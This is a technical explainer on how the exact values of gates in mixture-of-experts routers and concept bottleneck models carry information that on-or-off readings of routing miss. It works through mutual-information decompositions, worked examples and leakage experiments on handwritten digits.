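# Continuous gate values as hidden information channels in soft routing

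## Gates, routers and the weighted sum

A gate in a neural network is a learned function of the input whose outputs multiply other parts of the network. A gate value of zero removes the part it multiplies from the calculation, a value of one lets that part through at full strength, and most gates can output anything in between. Gates let one network process different inputs in different ways. People who study a trained network also use its gates as a record of what it did, reading a value near one as a module switched on and a value near zero as a module switched off. A hidden information channel exists when the exact gate value, which later layers receive, varies with some fact about the input that this on-or-off reading does not show.

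In *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, Li (2026) traces the design to a 1991 proposal by Jacobs and colleagues. Later systems kept its three parts: a gate, a set of modules, and an operation that combines the modules' outputs by weight. A gate that distributes an input among several modules is called a router, and those modules are called experts. The term "expert" is slightly misleading because no one assigns the modules their specialties. The router and experts are usually trained together, and any specialization develops during training.

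In *Modular Deep Learning*, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) distinguish the routing function, which scores the modules, from the aggregation function, which combines their outputs, but observe that most systems do both at once. Much of the difficulty in interpreting gates arises because the same number usually both selects a module and scales its output.

### From scores to weights

A router first computes a real-valued score s_i for each module i, typically by multiplying the input vector x by a trained matrix. A function then turns the scores into gate values, and two such functions are common.

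An independent sigmoid treats each module on its own:

g_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_i))

A large positive score gives a value near one, a large negative score gives a value near zero, and a score of zero gives exactly one half. Several modules can be on at once, or none can be on.

A softmax makes the modules compete for a fixed total:

g_i = e^(s_i/T) / (e^(s_1/T) + … + e^(s_n/T))

These weights are positive and sum to one. The number T, which divides the scores, is the temperature. It is one unless someone sets it otherwise, and lower values push the weights towards a one-hot vector, with a single one and zeros elsewhere. (Some authors multiply by their temperature, so that "high" and "low" swap meanings.)

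Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding five to every score leaves the weights unchanged, but it would change every sigmoid gate. *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes this dependence on relative scores as a defect, because an expert that suits an input very well loses weight whenever another expert suits it better.

Whichever function produces the gate values, the layer combines the experts' outputs E_i(x) in a weighted sum. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, gave it the form that language models still use:

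y = g_1(x) E_1(x) + g_2(x) E_2(x) + … + g_n(x) E_n(x)

### Two experts, two inputs

Suppose a layer has two experts, A and B, that each output a single number. For one input, the router's scores are 2 for A and 1 for B. The softmax at temperature one gives A a weight of e^2 / (e^2 + e^1), or about 0.73, and B a weight of about 0.27. If A outputs 10 and B outputs 4, the layer outputs 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, which is about 8.39 with unrounded weights. If the experts output the same 10 and 4 for another input but the scores are 3 and 0, the weights are about 0.95 and 0.05, and the layer outputs about 9.72, again with unrounded weights.

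| | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A and B | 2 and 1 | 3 and 0 |
| Softmax weights | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.95 and 0.05 |
| Layer output y | 8.39 | 9.72 |
| What an observer writes down | expert A | expert A |

An observer who rounds 0.73 and 0.95 up to one, and 0.27 and 0.05 down to zero, correctly reports that the router chose expert A both times. But the layer's output differs between the two inputs, and in this example a later layer could recover A's weight exactly by computing (y − 4) / 6. Real experts output long vectors that change with the input, which makes the weight harder to recover but doesn't rule it out.

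Rounding the gate's output gives the selection, meaning which modules the router chose or whether a gate counts as on or off. The gate magnitude is the exact numerical value, which contains more detail than the selection it implies. In the table, only the magnitude varies.

Sigmoids turn the same scores of 2 and 1 into 0.88 and 0.73, so an observer who rounds at one half reports that both experts were on. Temperature changes the size of the weights but not their order. Halving it raises A's softmax weight on the first input from 0.73 to 0.88, and at T = 0.1 the weight is 0.99995.

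### Concept bottlenecks and mixtures of experts

Most of the evidence about gate magnitudes comes from two systems, and they use gates for quite different reasons.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then uses them to predict its answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built one that graded knee x-rays for arthritis using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour. This design is useful because people can correct the concept predictions. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact of the image can correct that value and see the predicted grade change.

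In the bird model, each concept had a real-valued score, and a sigmoid turned the score into a probability that the attribute was present. The second stage was a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept's number by a fixed coefficient for each species and adds up the results. This is a weighted sum with constants in place of the experts, so a concept score fits the definition of a gate. In two of the three training schemes, the second stage received the logits, the scores before the sigmoid, which have no upper or lower limit, rather than a yes or no. The third scheme trained the second stage on true yes-or-no labels but still fed it predictions when the model was in use. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this use of unrounded values as soft concept encoding. The rounded concepts of the 2020 bird models matched the labels about 97 per cent of the time,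 which is a good reason to trust the names, but later experiments on similar models found that the unrounded scores carried information beyond what the names described.

In a language model, a mixture-of-experts layer replaces a block of the network with many parallel experts and a router. The router runs separately for every token (a word or a piece of one) in every such layer. The purpose is to save computation. The model can skip any expert whose gate is exactly zero, so it can hold far more parameters than it uses on any one token. In 2017 Shazeer and colleagues reached 137 billion parameters this way. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for a given token, and uses 16 of its 896 routed experts at a time, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert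 Strikes Back*, call the architecture the dominant choice for scaling large language models.

These routers keep only the k highest-scoring experts, a hard step, and then weight those experts by real numbers, a soft one. The two steps can use different scores. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes how Kimi K3's router selects experts by a sigmoid score plus a per-expert correction, but computes the weights from the sigmoid scores alone, rescaled to sum to one. An expert with a large correction can therefore be selected and still receive a small weight. The scoring function also varies between models. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports a softmax in Qwen3-30B-A3B and a sigmoid in GLM-4.5-Air, and notes that the sigmoid generally spreads the weight much more evenly.

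### Reading a gate as a choice

A readable gate is useful because, if each expert handles one sort of input, knowing which experts ran partly explains the answer at a scale a person can take in. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) treats readable routing as a natural corollary of expert specialisation, but shows that the specialities are untidy. In gpt-oss-20b, the 20 features that best predicted each expert's use fell into an average of 11 unrelated clusters of meaning. Descriptions that combined several such features still predicted routing better than descriptions based on token statistics, scoring 0.49 against 0.30. Herbst and colleagues found that experts specialise in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, rather than broad subjects.

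Other groups design for interpretability from the start. Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, aim for expert assignments that a person can interpret. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2025), in *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, compare each token with a stored vector for every expert, so anyone can trace a routing decision to a similarity score. In their example sentence, the word "film" went to an expert for film-related tokens with weight 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 went elsewhere. "The" split 0.77 to 0.23. "In" split evenly between two experts for prepositions, so rounding could not select one of them.

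The tools mostly record which experts were selected. Lasy and colleagues score an explanation on predicting whether a token went to an expert. The router diagnostics in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) count the selected experts and leave out their weights. A benchmark in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) averages the weights, but then keeps only the largest of 15 and compares its name with the input's topic label. *The Knowledge Layer Model* also warns that an audit record must not present routing weights as a causal explanation. One reason, from Herbst and colleagues, is that a selected expert can output a vector close to zero and so contribute almost nothing.

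Trained gates are often nearly one-hot, which makes rounding them look harmless. In the four-expert models of *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026), the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they spread over the experts, averaged at most 0.166, compared with 1.386 for an even spread. In one configuration, an average of only 1.03 experts accounted for 70 per cent of the weight. The weights are less concentrated in *LaMER* (2026), which describes a system that uses a router over four experts to find the object in a picture that a phrase refers to. The same expert has the largest weight in all eight example pictures, but that weight ranges from 0.31 to 0.58. A later step computes with one minus the largest weight, which ranges from 0.42 to 0.69, so recording only the top expert would miss variation that enters the calculation. Eight pictures are too few to show whether that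 variation matters for the task.

The observer's record rounds each gate value to on or off, but the network uses the unrounded value. Gates of 0.73 and 0.95 are both recorded as on, yet they give a module's output different weights in the sum that later layers receive. If the network learns to use that difference during training, its answer can depend on facts about the input that the record doesn't contain. An auditor using the record would correctly identify which modules were on but miss part of the information the gates passed along.

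### Why training shapes the exact value

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training procedure measures the error on some examples, calculates how a tiny change in each trainable number would change that error, and moves each number a small step in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure can train a router only if a tiny change in a score changes the output.

With a softmax over two experts at temperature one, a small increase in A's score changes the output by about g_A × g_B × (E_A − E_B) times that increase. On the first input above this is 0.73 × 0.27 × 6, or about 1.18, so raising A's score from 2 to 2.01 raises the output by about 0.012. If the correct output were 9, the present 8.39 would be too low, and gradient descent would raise A's score. Expert A already has the larger weight, so this step doesn't change which expert ranks first and only increases A's weight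 to reduce the error. The training signal therefore reaches the router through the exact gate values, including the decimals that an observer rounds away. Shazeer and colleagues trained their gates this way, and pointed out that when the router keeps more than one expert, the weights of the kept experts have nonzero derivatives.

An argmax gate would remove the decimals. It gives weight one to the expert with the highest score and zero to all the others, so the observer's record matches the number in the calculation exactly. But raising A's score from 2 to 2.01 under an argmax leaves the weights at one and zero and the output at 10, so the derivative is zero. The same holds for any pair of unequal scores. At an exact tie, the output jumps between 4 and 10 and has no derivative. Because ties make up a vanishingly small share of all possible scores, mathematicians say that the gradient is zero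 almost everywhere. As Pfeiffer and colleagues explain, ordinary gradient descent therefore cannot learn a discrete selection, and methods for making gates discrete, such as Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gating, have to get a training signal from somewhere else.

### Counting what a gate gives away

Whether a gate magnitude tells anyone anything is a question about many inputs together, and mutual information is the usual measure for it. Uncertainty comes in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits that knowing B removes, on average, from the uncertainty about A:

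I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A) is the uncertainty about A before B is known, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If A and B are independent, the difference H(A) − H(A|B) is zero.

Suppose the first input in the table stands for every French sentence and the second for every Spanish one, and the two languages are equally common. Before seeing the gate, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the language. The selection is "expert A" in both cases, so it removes none of that uncertainty. The magnitude is 0.73 for French and 0.95 for Spanish, so it removes all of it. If the magnitude indicated the correct language only 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, it would convey about 0.53 bits. These figures measure what an observer could infer from the gate, not its capacity (the most it could carry in principle) or whether later layers use the information.

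The near-one-hot gates in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* can still carry information about the input. Their low entropy describes how the weight for a single input is spread over the experts, while mutual information depends on how the weights change from one input to the next. If a two-expert gate gives expert A a weight of 0.97 on every French sentence and 0.99 on every Spanish one, its entropy is 0.135 for French and 0.056 for Spanish. Both values are below the 0.166 reported in that paper, yet the weights separate the two languages perfectly.

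## How much information a gate's choice and its exact value can each carry

In the French and Spanish example, the selection carried nothing about the language and the weight carried everything. Many gates fall somewhere in between, so a useful measure has to divide the information in a gate between its choice and its exact value. Let G be the full vector of gate values, S the selection that those values imply, and Y the task label, meaning the answer that the network learns to predict. The mutual information between the label and the gate is

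I(Y;G) = H(Y) − H(Y|G)

Adding and subtracting H(Y|S), the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows only the selection, gives

I(Y;G) = [H(Y) − H(Y|S)] + [H(Y|S) − H(Y|G)]

The first bracket is I(Y;S) by definition. The second bracket needs one more fact, which is that S is a function of G. Anyone who has the exact gate values can round them and work out the selection, so learning S after G removes no further uncertainty. H(Y|G) therefore equals H(Y|G,S), and the second bracket becomes H(Y|S) − H(Y|G,S). Information theorists call this difference the conditional mutual information and write it I(Y;G|S). The result is

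I(Y;G) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;G|S)

The first term measures the selection channel, through which the pattern of selections carries information. The second measures the magnitude channel, through which gate magnitudes carry information once the selection is known. The second term equals the number of bits the exact gate values give about the label among inputs that share a selection, averaged over selections and weighted by how often each occurs. Neither term can be negative.

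A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the gate's choice and exact value together can carry at most one bit about it, however many decimals the gate has. The router computes G from its input alone, so G cannot contain more information about the label than that input does.

### The same expert every time

Suppose a softmax router has two experts and the label Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The same expert always gets the larger weight, which is 0.90 when Y = 0 and 0.97 when Y = 1.

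The selection never changes, so observing it leaves the one bit of uncertainty about the label unchanged, and I(Y;S) is 0. The exact weight determines the label, so I(Y;G|S) is 1 bit. A log of this router's choices would list the same expert for every input, and an engineer reading it might reasonably conclude that the router was no longer doing anything.

A small change to the example shows why the second term is conditional on S. Each expert is now on top half the time, whatever the label. When expert A is on top, its weight is 0.90 for Y = 0 and 0.97 for Y = 1, and when expert B is on top, the two values swap. The identity of the top expert carries 0 bits about the label. The size of the top weight, recorded without the expert's name, also carries 0 bits, because each value is equally likely under either label. An auditor who tested the two columns of the log separately would miss the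 1 bit they carry together, all of which belongs to the magnitude channel.

The nearest published quantity is the leakage measure in Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They measure leakage as I(y;ĉ|c), the information about the label y that the soft concept scores ĉ add once the hard concepts c are known. Their c is a person's annotation, not the model's own rounded score. If a model misses bone spurs mainly in patients with mild arthritis, its yes-or-no output carries information about the arthritis grade that the annotation lacks. Their measure counts this information as leakage, while the decomposition above assigns it to the selection channel because rounding preserves it.

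### How a later layer recovers the weight

Information in a gate value matters to the network only if later layers can get at it, and they receive the experts' weighted sum, not the gate itself. With two experts and weights w and 1 − w, that sum is

y = w E1 + (1 − w) E2 = E2 + w (E1 − E2)

As w goes from zero to one, the output moves along a straight line from E2 to E1, and w is its position on the line. A dot product, the operation with which an ordinary neuron begins, is enough to read that position. Write d for E1 − E2. Then d·y = d·E2 + w|d|², which rearranges to

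w = (d·y − d·E2) / |d|²

For example, let E1 be (3, 1) and E2 be (1, 2), so d is (2, −1), |d|² is 5 and d·E2 is 0. A weight of 0.90 produces the output (2.80, 1.10), and a weight of 0.97 produces (2.94, 1.03). The dot products with d are 4.50 and 4.85, and dividing by 5 recovers 0.90 and 0.97. The two outputs are close, but a later neuron can amplify the difference. If it multiplies the recovered weight by 100, subtracts 93.5 and applies a sigmoid, it outputs about 0.03 for the first label and 0.97 for the second.

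This calculation treats E1 and E2 as fixed, but real experts' outputs change with the input. A reader that projects onto a fixed direction r gets r·E2(x) + w r·(E1(x) − E2(x)), and it can recover w only if r·E2(x) and r·(E1(x) − E2(x)) both stay fairly steady as x changes. This condition is easier to meet when the vectors have thousands of coordinates. For example, if expert 1 always adds 5 to some coordinate and expert 2 always leaves it at zero, that coordinate of the output is 5w, whatever the experts do elsewhere. Ordinary training does not rule this out. If the two experts produce the same vector, d is zero and the weight has no effect on anything downstream.

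A weight applied in one layer can remain legible many layers later, although by then other layers have added their own outputs to the signal. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) and described their residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output. Each layer takes its input from this sum by a linear projection, and whatever it adds stays in the sum until another layer removes it. Kim, Soro and Hwang (2026), in *Distribution-Consistent Inference for Dynamic Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, report that most modern mixture-of-experts language models still add expert outputs to a residual stream.

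### When normalisation removes the scale

Language models also rescale their vectors at regular points, which can erase part of the information in the gate values. The common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared coordinate) and multiplies each coordinate by a trained constant. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, showed that the result doesn't change when the whole input vector grows by some factor, because the root mean square grows by the same factor. The output therefore carries no information about the input vector's length. An older method has the same property for each individual input (*Layer Normalization*, 2016). *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that RMSNorm's output always lies on an ellipsoid fixed by the trained constants.

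Normalising a layer's output removes any scale its gates share but keeps their proportions. If the layer uses a single expert and outputs g E(x), normalising that output directly removes g. With two sigmoid gates, normalisation makes the pair 0.90 and 0.45 indistinguishable from the pair 0.80 and 0.40, since each is a multiple of the other. The pairs in the running example remain distinguishable because the ratio of 0.90 to 0.10 is 9, while the ratio of 0.97 to 0.03 is about 32.

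The shared scale survives, however, if the layer adds its output to the residual stream before normalisation. Normalisation then acts on r + g E(x), where r is what earlier layers put in the stream and does not grow with g. Take r = (3, 0) and E(x) = (0, 4). A gate of 0.5 gives (3, 2) and a gate of 1 gives (3, 4). Dividing each by its root mean square gives (1.18, 0.78) and (0.85, 1.13). The gate value is still present in the result, as the proportion between what the expert added and what was already there.

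Kim and colleagues found that real models are sensitive to the size of the experts' combined output relative to the residual stream. This relative size grew when they ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with fewer than its usual eight experts per token. With four experts, average accuracy on eight tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 74.4% to 66.5%. Shifting and rescaling each coordinate of the output to its usual mean and spread raised accuracy to 72.2%, without restoring any of the missing experts. So most of the loss came from the output's unusual size and spread, which the later layers handled badly. The later routers also chose different experts as the number fell, and Kim and colleagues suggest that the change of scale may contribute to that. If it does, a difference in magnitude at one layer can change which experts the next layer selects.

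Models differ in where they apply normalisation. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports that the language models Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 normalise each sublayer's output. A mixture-of-experts layer built that way would lose its gates' shared scale before the output reached the residual stream. *GC-MoE K3* describes a similar design in Kimi K3, which sums the outputs of its 16 routed experts, applies RMSNorm to the sum, then projects the result and adds it to the rest. RMSNorm almost exactly cancels an optional constant that multiplies the sum. But Kimi K3 has already rescaled its 16 weights to sum to one, so they have no free common scale to lose, and their 15 independent proportions pass through.

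### Counting the free numbers

That figure of 15 is the number of gate values that can still vary independently once the selection is fixed. We can count these for any gate design.

| Gate design | Free continuous numbers | The same, if the layer normalises its output before adding it to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| N independent sigmoids | N | N − 1 |
| Softmax over N experts | N − 1 | N − 1 |
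| Top-k without renormalisation | k | k − 1 |
| Top-k with renormalisation | k − 1 | k − 1 |
| Top-1 with renormalisation | 0 | 0 |

With sigmoid gates, all N values can vary independently. Softmax values sum to one, so only N − 1 are free. In hard top-k gating with k smaller than N, if the softmax runs over all N experts before selection, the k selected weights sum to less than one, but their total is not fixed, so all k are free. Renormalising these weights to sum to one leaves k − 1 free values. When k is one, the renormalised weight is always exactly one, whatever the score was, so the magnitude channel at that layer carries no information. Unit-scale gating has the same effect for any k because it gives every selected expert a weight of one.

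The sum of the selected weights, which renormalisation removes, can be informative. In *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Chen and Yao (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Before renormalisation, the eight selected weights sum to 0.182 on average for Wikipedia text and 0.170 for computer code. The gap is small and concerns only averages, but it suggests that the sum varies with the kind of text. Qwen3.6 divides the weights by their sum, so later layers never receive the sum directly. A router that skipped this division would pass on the sum as well as the seven independent proportions among the eight weights.

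### Bits in a choice and bits in a weight

The count of free numbers is a poor measure of information in bits, because a single real number of unlimited precision could in principle carry any amount of information. Computers store numbers at finite precision, so the information a gate's exact value can carry can be compared with the information its selection can carry.

Each of the 32 layers in the 2023 model Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct has eight experts and selects two per token. *Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) gives the weights as a softmax over those two alone, so they sum to 1 and one determines the other. There are 28 ways to choose 2 experts from 8, so the choice can carry at most log2 28, or about 4.8 bits. The larger weight lies between 0.5 and 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI hardware,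 seven bits hold the fraction, so there are 2^7 = 128 values from 0.5 up to but not including 1. The weight can therefore carry 7 bits, more than the choice of experts.

The figure of 7 bits doesn't count which of the two experts has the larger weight, which can add up to one more bit. An observer who logs the selected experts captures this bit only if the log keeps their rank order. The smaller weight can also be more precise than the larger one, because floating-point formats space their values more finely near zero. Neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.004 apart around 0.97 and about 0.0001 apart around 0.03. If the software rounds the two weights separately, the smaller one preserves differences that the larger one loses. With 32-bit numbers, which have 23 fraction bits, a single weight between 0.5 and 1 can carry 23 bits.

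Precision can also change during the computation. The implementation in *GC-MoE K3* stores router scores and adds up the experts' outputs in 32 bits, then rounds each coordinate of the sum to bfloat16. This rounding limits what any one coordinate reveals about the weights, but a reader that combines many of the sum's 3,584 coordinates can average out much of the rounding error.

How much of a gate's information lies in its choice of experts and how much in its exact value depends on the design. In a router with hundreds of experts, the choice alone can carry over a hundred bits. A gate with few possible selections can still carry a lot of information through its exact value.

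### Capacity and use

These figures are all capacities, the most that a channel could carry. If a router gives its top expert a weight of 0.8 on every input, its magnitudes carry no information, even though a bfloat16 gate in that range has 7 bits of capacity.

Khalesi and Deylam Salehi (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts under Finite-Rate Gating*, treat a gate as a communication channel. They call the mutual information it achieves the "gating rate" and reserve "capacity" for an outside limit on that rate. Their gate outputs only the index of one expert, which then answers alone, so the theory covers the information in the gate's choice but not in its exact value. In a follow-up, *Expert Routing for Communication-Efficient MoE via Finite Expert Banks*, Deylam Salehi and Khalesi (2026) used 25 small classifiers of handwritten digits as experts. A choice among 25 can carry at most about 4.6 bits.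 They kept the number of experts fixed and varied a penalty on the rate. With a heavy penalty, the best gate sent every image to the same classifier and the rate fell to about zero. With almost no penalty, it sent each image to the classifier that handled it best, and the rate came close to its maximum for those images.

A network may not use the information that a gate carries. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating information that can be decoded from a network as information that the network uses, and cites language models that encode grammatical properties irrelevant to their training task. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a decoder could accurately recover the count from the internal vectors for the objects,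 yet replacing those vectors did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding vectors did change the answer, although a decoder could recover little about the count from them.

Those experiments did not involve gates, but the same distinction applies here. In the 0.90/0.97 example, a statistician with access to the weights can recover the label perfectly, but the network does not use that bit if no later layer projects onto a direction in which the two experts differ. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information and observing what happens downstream. In this example, that would mean fixing the top weight at 0.935 for every input, keeping the choice of expert unchanged, and checking whether the network gets worse at predicting Y.

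Chen and Yao ran a broad version of this test on Qwen3.6. They kept the eight experts the router chose but weighted them equally. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose 49.7% on Wikipedia text, from 6.64 to 9.95, and 20.3% on code. Drawing the eight experts at random in proportion to the router's probabilities, instead of taking the top eight, raised it by 310% and 135%, respectively. The choice of experts matters more to this model than the weights do, but the weights also affect its predictions. The test doesn't establish that later layers decode hidden facts from the weights, because equal weights also disrupt the mixture by giving the eighth-best expert as much influence as the best, and the model had never trained with weights like that. Testing the magnitude channel would require choosing a particular label Y and changing the weights to remove the information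 about Y while disturbing little else.

### By-products and trained encodings

Gate magnitudes will carry some information about the label whether or not it helps reduce the training loss. The router computes its scores from the input, and the label usually depends on the input too, so the scores and the label tend to correlate. For example, if long film reviews are more often negative and also produce larger router scores, the gate weights will carry information about sentiment.

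Training can also put the information in a gate's exact value, because gradient descent adjusts gate values to reduce the error on the label. If a later layer can use the difference between 0.90 and 0.97, training will tend to make that difference more reliable. This can be called deliberate encoding, as long as "deliberate" isn't taken to mean that anyone intended it.

Concept bottleneck models make the two sources easier to separate because their designers can choose the order of training. In what Ragkousis and Parbhoo call sequential training, the concept predictor first learns from concept annotations alone, then a second model learns to predict the label from its scores. The second model cannot alter those scores, so any extra information it finds in them is a by-product of learning the concepts. Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so the label error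 can directly shape the concept scores. A small λ allows this even when it makes the concepts less accurate. Ragkousis and Parbhoo, citing work from 2021, say this makes joint models more prone to leakage. They add that the resulting probabilities no longer reflect how confident the model is about the concept, which makes explanations based on them harder to follow.

A mixture-of-experts router normally trains together with the rest of the network, so the order of training can't show whether its gate values learned to encode the label or carry label information only as a by-product. Measuring I(Y;G|S) for a router frozen at its random starting values would give a rough baseline, because no label error has shaped those values. The distinction matters for any remedy, since blocking the gradient through the gate values would prevent learned encoding but leave the by-products, which later layers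 could still learn to use.

### Gates that look saturated

Engineers often call a gate saturated when its values cluster near one end of the range. For example, a layer might have eight sigmoid gates that are all above 0.9 on every input. In the decomposition, S is then constant and I(Y;S) is 0, so any information these gates carry about the label is in the magnitude channel. An observer who rounds the gate values will record all eight modules as switched on for every input, and may conclude that the gates have no effect.

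In exact arithmetic, a gate limited to values between 0.9 and 1 can carry as much information about the label as one that uses the full range from 0 to 1. Replacing each value g with 0.9 + 0.1g maps the full range onto the narrow one, and because this operation is reversible, the gate's mutual information with the label stays the same. Finite precision reduces the capacity, but bfloat16 still has 26 values from 0.9 to 1 inclusive, enough for about 4.7 bits per gate, and a yes-or-no label needs only one bit.

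Values above 0.9 also cover a wide range of scores. A sigmoid turns a score of 2.2 into 0.90, 3.5 into 0.97 and 6.9 into 0.999, so every score from 2.2 upward ends up in the top tenth of the sigmoid's output range. A concept bottleneck model that passes on the raw scores, as two of the 2020 training schemes did, avoids this compression. In a softmax over two experts, raising the top weight from 0.90 to 0.97 cuts the other expert's weight from 0.10 to 0.03. If that expert's output is large, the weighted sum also changes a lot.

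How well a later layer can distinguish two gate values depends on the gap between them multiplied by the distance between the experts' outputs, relative to other variation along the same direction. A gap of 0.07 is ample when nothing else varies, but wide variation hides it, which is why some designs add noise to their gates. Training adjusts saturated gates more slowly because the derivative of a sigmoid is g(1 − g), which falls from 0.25 at g = 0.5 to about 0.03 at g = 0.97. The training signal through a gate at 0.97 is therefore nearly nine times weaker than at 0.5, but not zero.

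## Experiments in which concept scores carried more than the concept

Gate values that all round to the same number can still differ in ways that distinguish inputs, and a small 2021 experiment on handwritten digits showed this in a trained network. Concept bottleneck models suit such experiments because each score has a stated meaning. If a score meant to indicate "this is a 4" helps a later network answer a question about images that contain no fours, the score must carry information other than the concept.

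### Parity without fours or fives

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task was to classify digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They also kept equal numbers of odd and even digits, so a classifier given the true concept labels could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

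They first trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 units to output a probability for each concept through a sigmoid. They used only the concept labels, so parity had no influence on this network. They then froze it and trained a second network, with the same architecture, to predict parity from the two probabilities. The second network reached 69% accuracy on the test images.

If both probabilities stay below one half, as they should given the labels, the selection is "no, no" for every image and I(Y;S) is 0. Everything the second network learned about parity then came through the magnitude channel. Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain at a given error rate. It implies that a network that answers a balanced yes-or-no question correctly 69% of the time must have received at least 0.11 bits about the answer. A better network might have extracted more.

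Two groups repeated the test in 2022. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues left out the digits 3 and 4 instead, and used a simpler reader that gives each image the majority label of the three training images with the most similar scores. This reader reached 67.3% on the soft scores and 50.5% after they rounded the scores to yes or no. *GlanceNets* reversed the design by using only 4s and 5s for the concept training and the other eight digits for the test. A linear reader still reached about 64%.

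### A probability records a distance

Mahinpei and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A concept classifier divides the space of possible images with a decision surface, on which the probability is exactly one half. Suppose the classifier is linear, with score s = w·x + b. The signed distance from an image x to the surface is d = s/|w|, so the probability is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−|w|d))

Each distance gives a different probability. Rounding p preserves which side of the surface the image is on but discards its distance. A deep network bends the surface, but its score still tends to grow or shrink with distance. If the concept never occurs in the data, training pushes the surface beyond all the images, which still lie at different distances from it. An image of a 7 might get a probability of 0.01 and an image of a 0 might get 0.001. Both round to "no", but a later network can tell them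 apart from the unrounded probabilities.

The distance helps predict parity only if it is related to parity, as it was in these images. Mahinpei and colleagues computed the first principal component of the data, which is the direction along which the images vary most. An image's position along that direction had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" score and −0.67 with the "is 5" score. A classifier that received only this position predicted parity with 86% accuracy. The concept scores therefore contained approximate information about a measurement that helps predict parity, although nobody had trained them to provide it.

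Lockhart and colleagues showed the mechanism in two-dimensional synthetic data they called blobs. Their first dataset has four clusters, centred at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is true for the upper two clusters and false for the lower two. The task label runs 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so each half contains one cluster of each label, and knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. If a concept classifier's score equals the height, its boundary is at zero and the sigmoid gives the cluster centres probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88. These round to 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is correct for the concept but useless for the task, while the unrounded values separate all four clusters. In the experiment, the soft scores gave 86% accuracy on the task and the rounded scores 50%. A second dataset imitated the parity test by making the concept false for every point. On that dataset,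 the soft scores gave 98% and the rounded scores 47%.

How much of the distance survives depends on the form of the output. Mahinpei and colleagues ran another experiment on points with two features and three mutually exclusive concepts. Task accuracy was 74.5% from the true concept labels, 99.3% from the raw features, and 95.9% from the unbounded outputs of a concept model trained without the task. Because the concepts exclude one another, only two of the three scores vary independently, but two numbers are enough to locate a point with two features. The concept model therefore did little more than change the data's coordinates. Putting a sigmoid on each output squeezes distant points together, which makes the task harder for the second network. With the sigmoids, accuracy fell to 89.5%, still well above what the labels allow. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a good task score may reflect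 choices of architecture and should not be treated as evidence that the concepts matter to the task.

### Concepts chosen at random

If concept scores are useful because they record positions, they should be useful even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this on 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7. They defined each concept by a random flat surface in the space of pixel values, labelled images on one side "true" and images on the other "false", and trained a concept model to predict these labels. A second network predicted whether the digit was odd or even, using either the soft scores or the yes-or-no values.

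| Random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no values | Accuracy from soft scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

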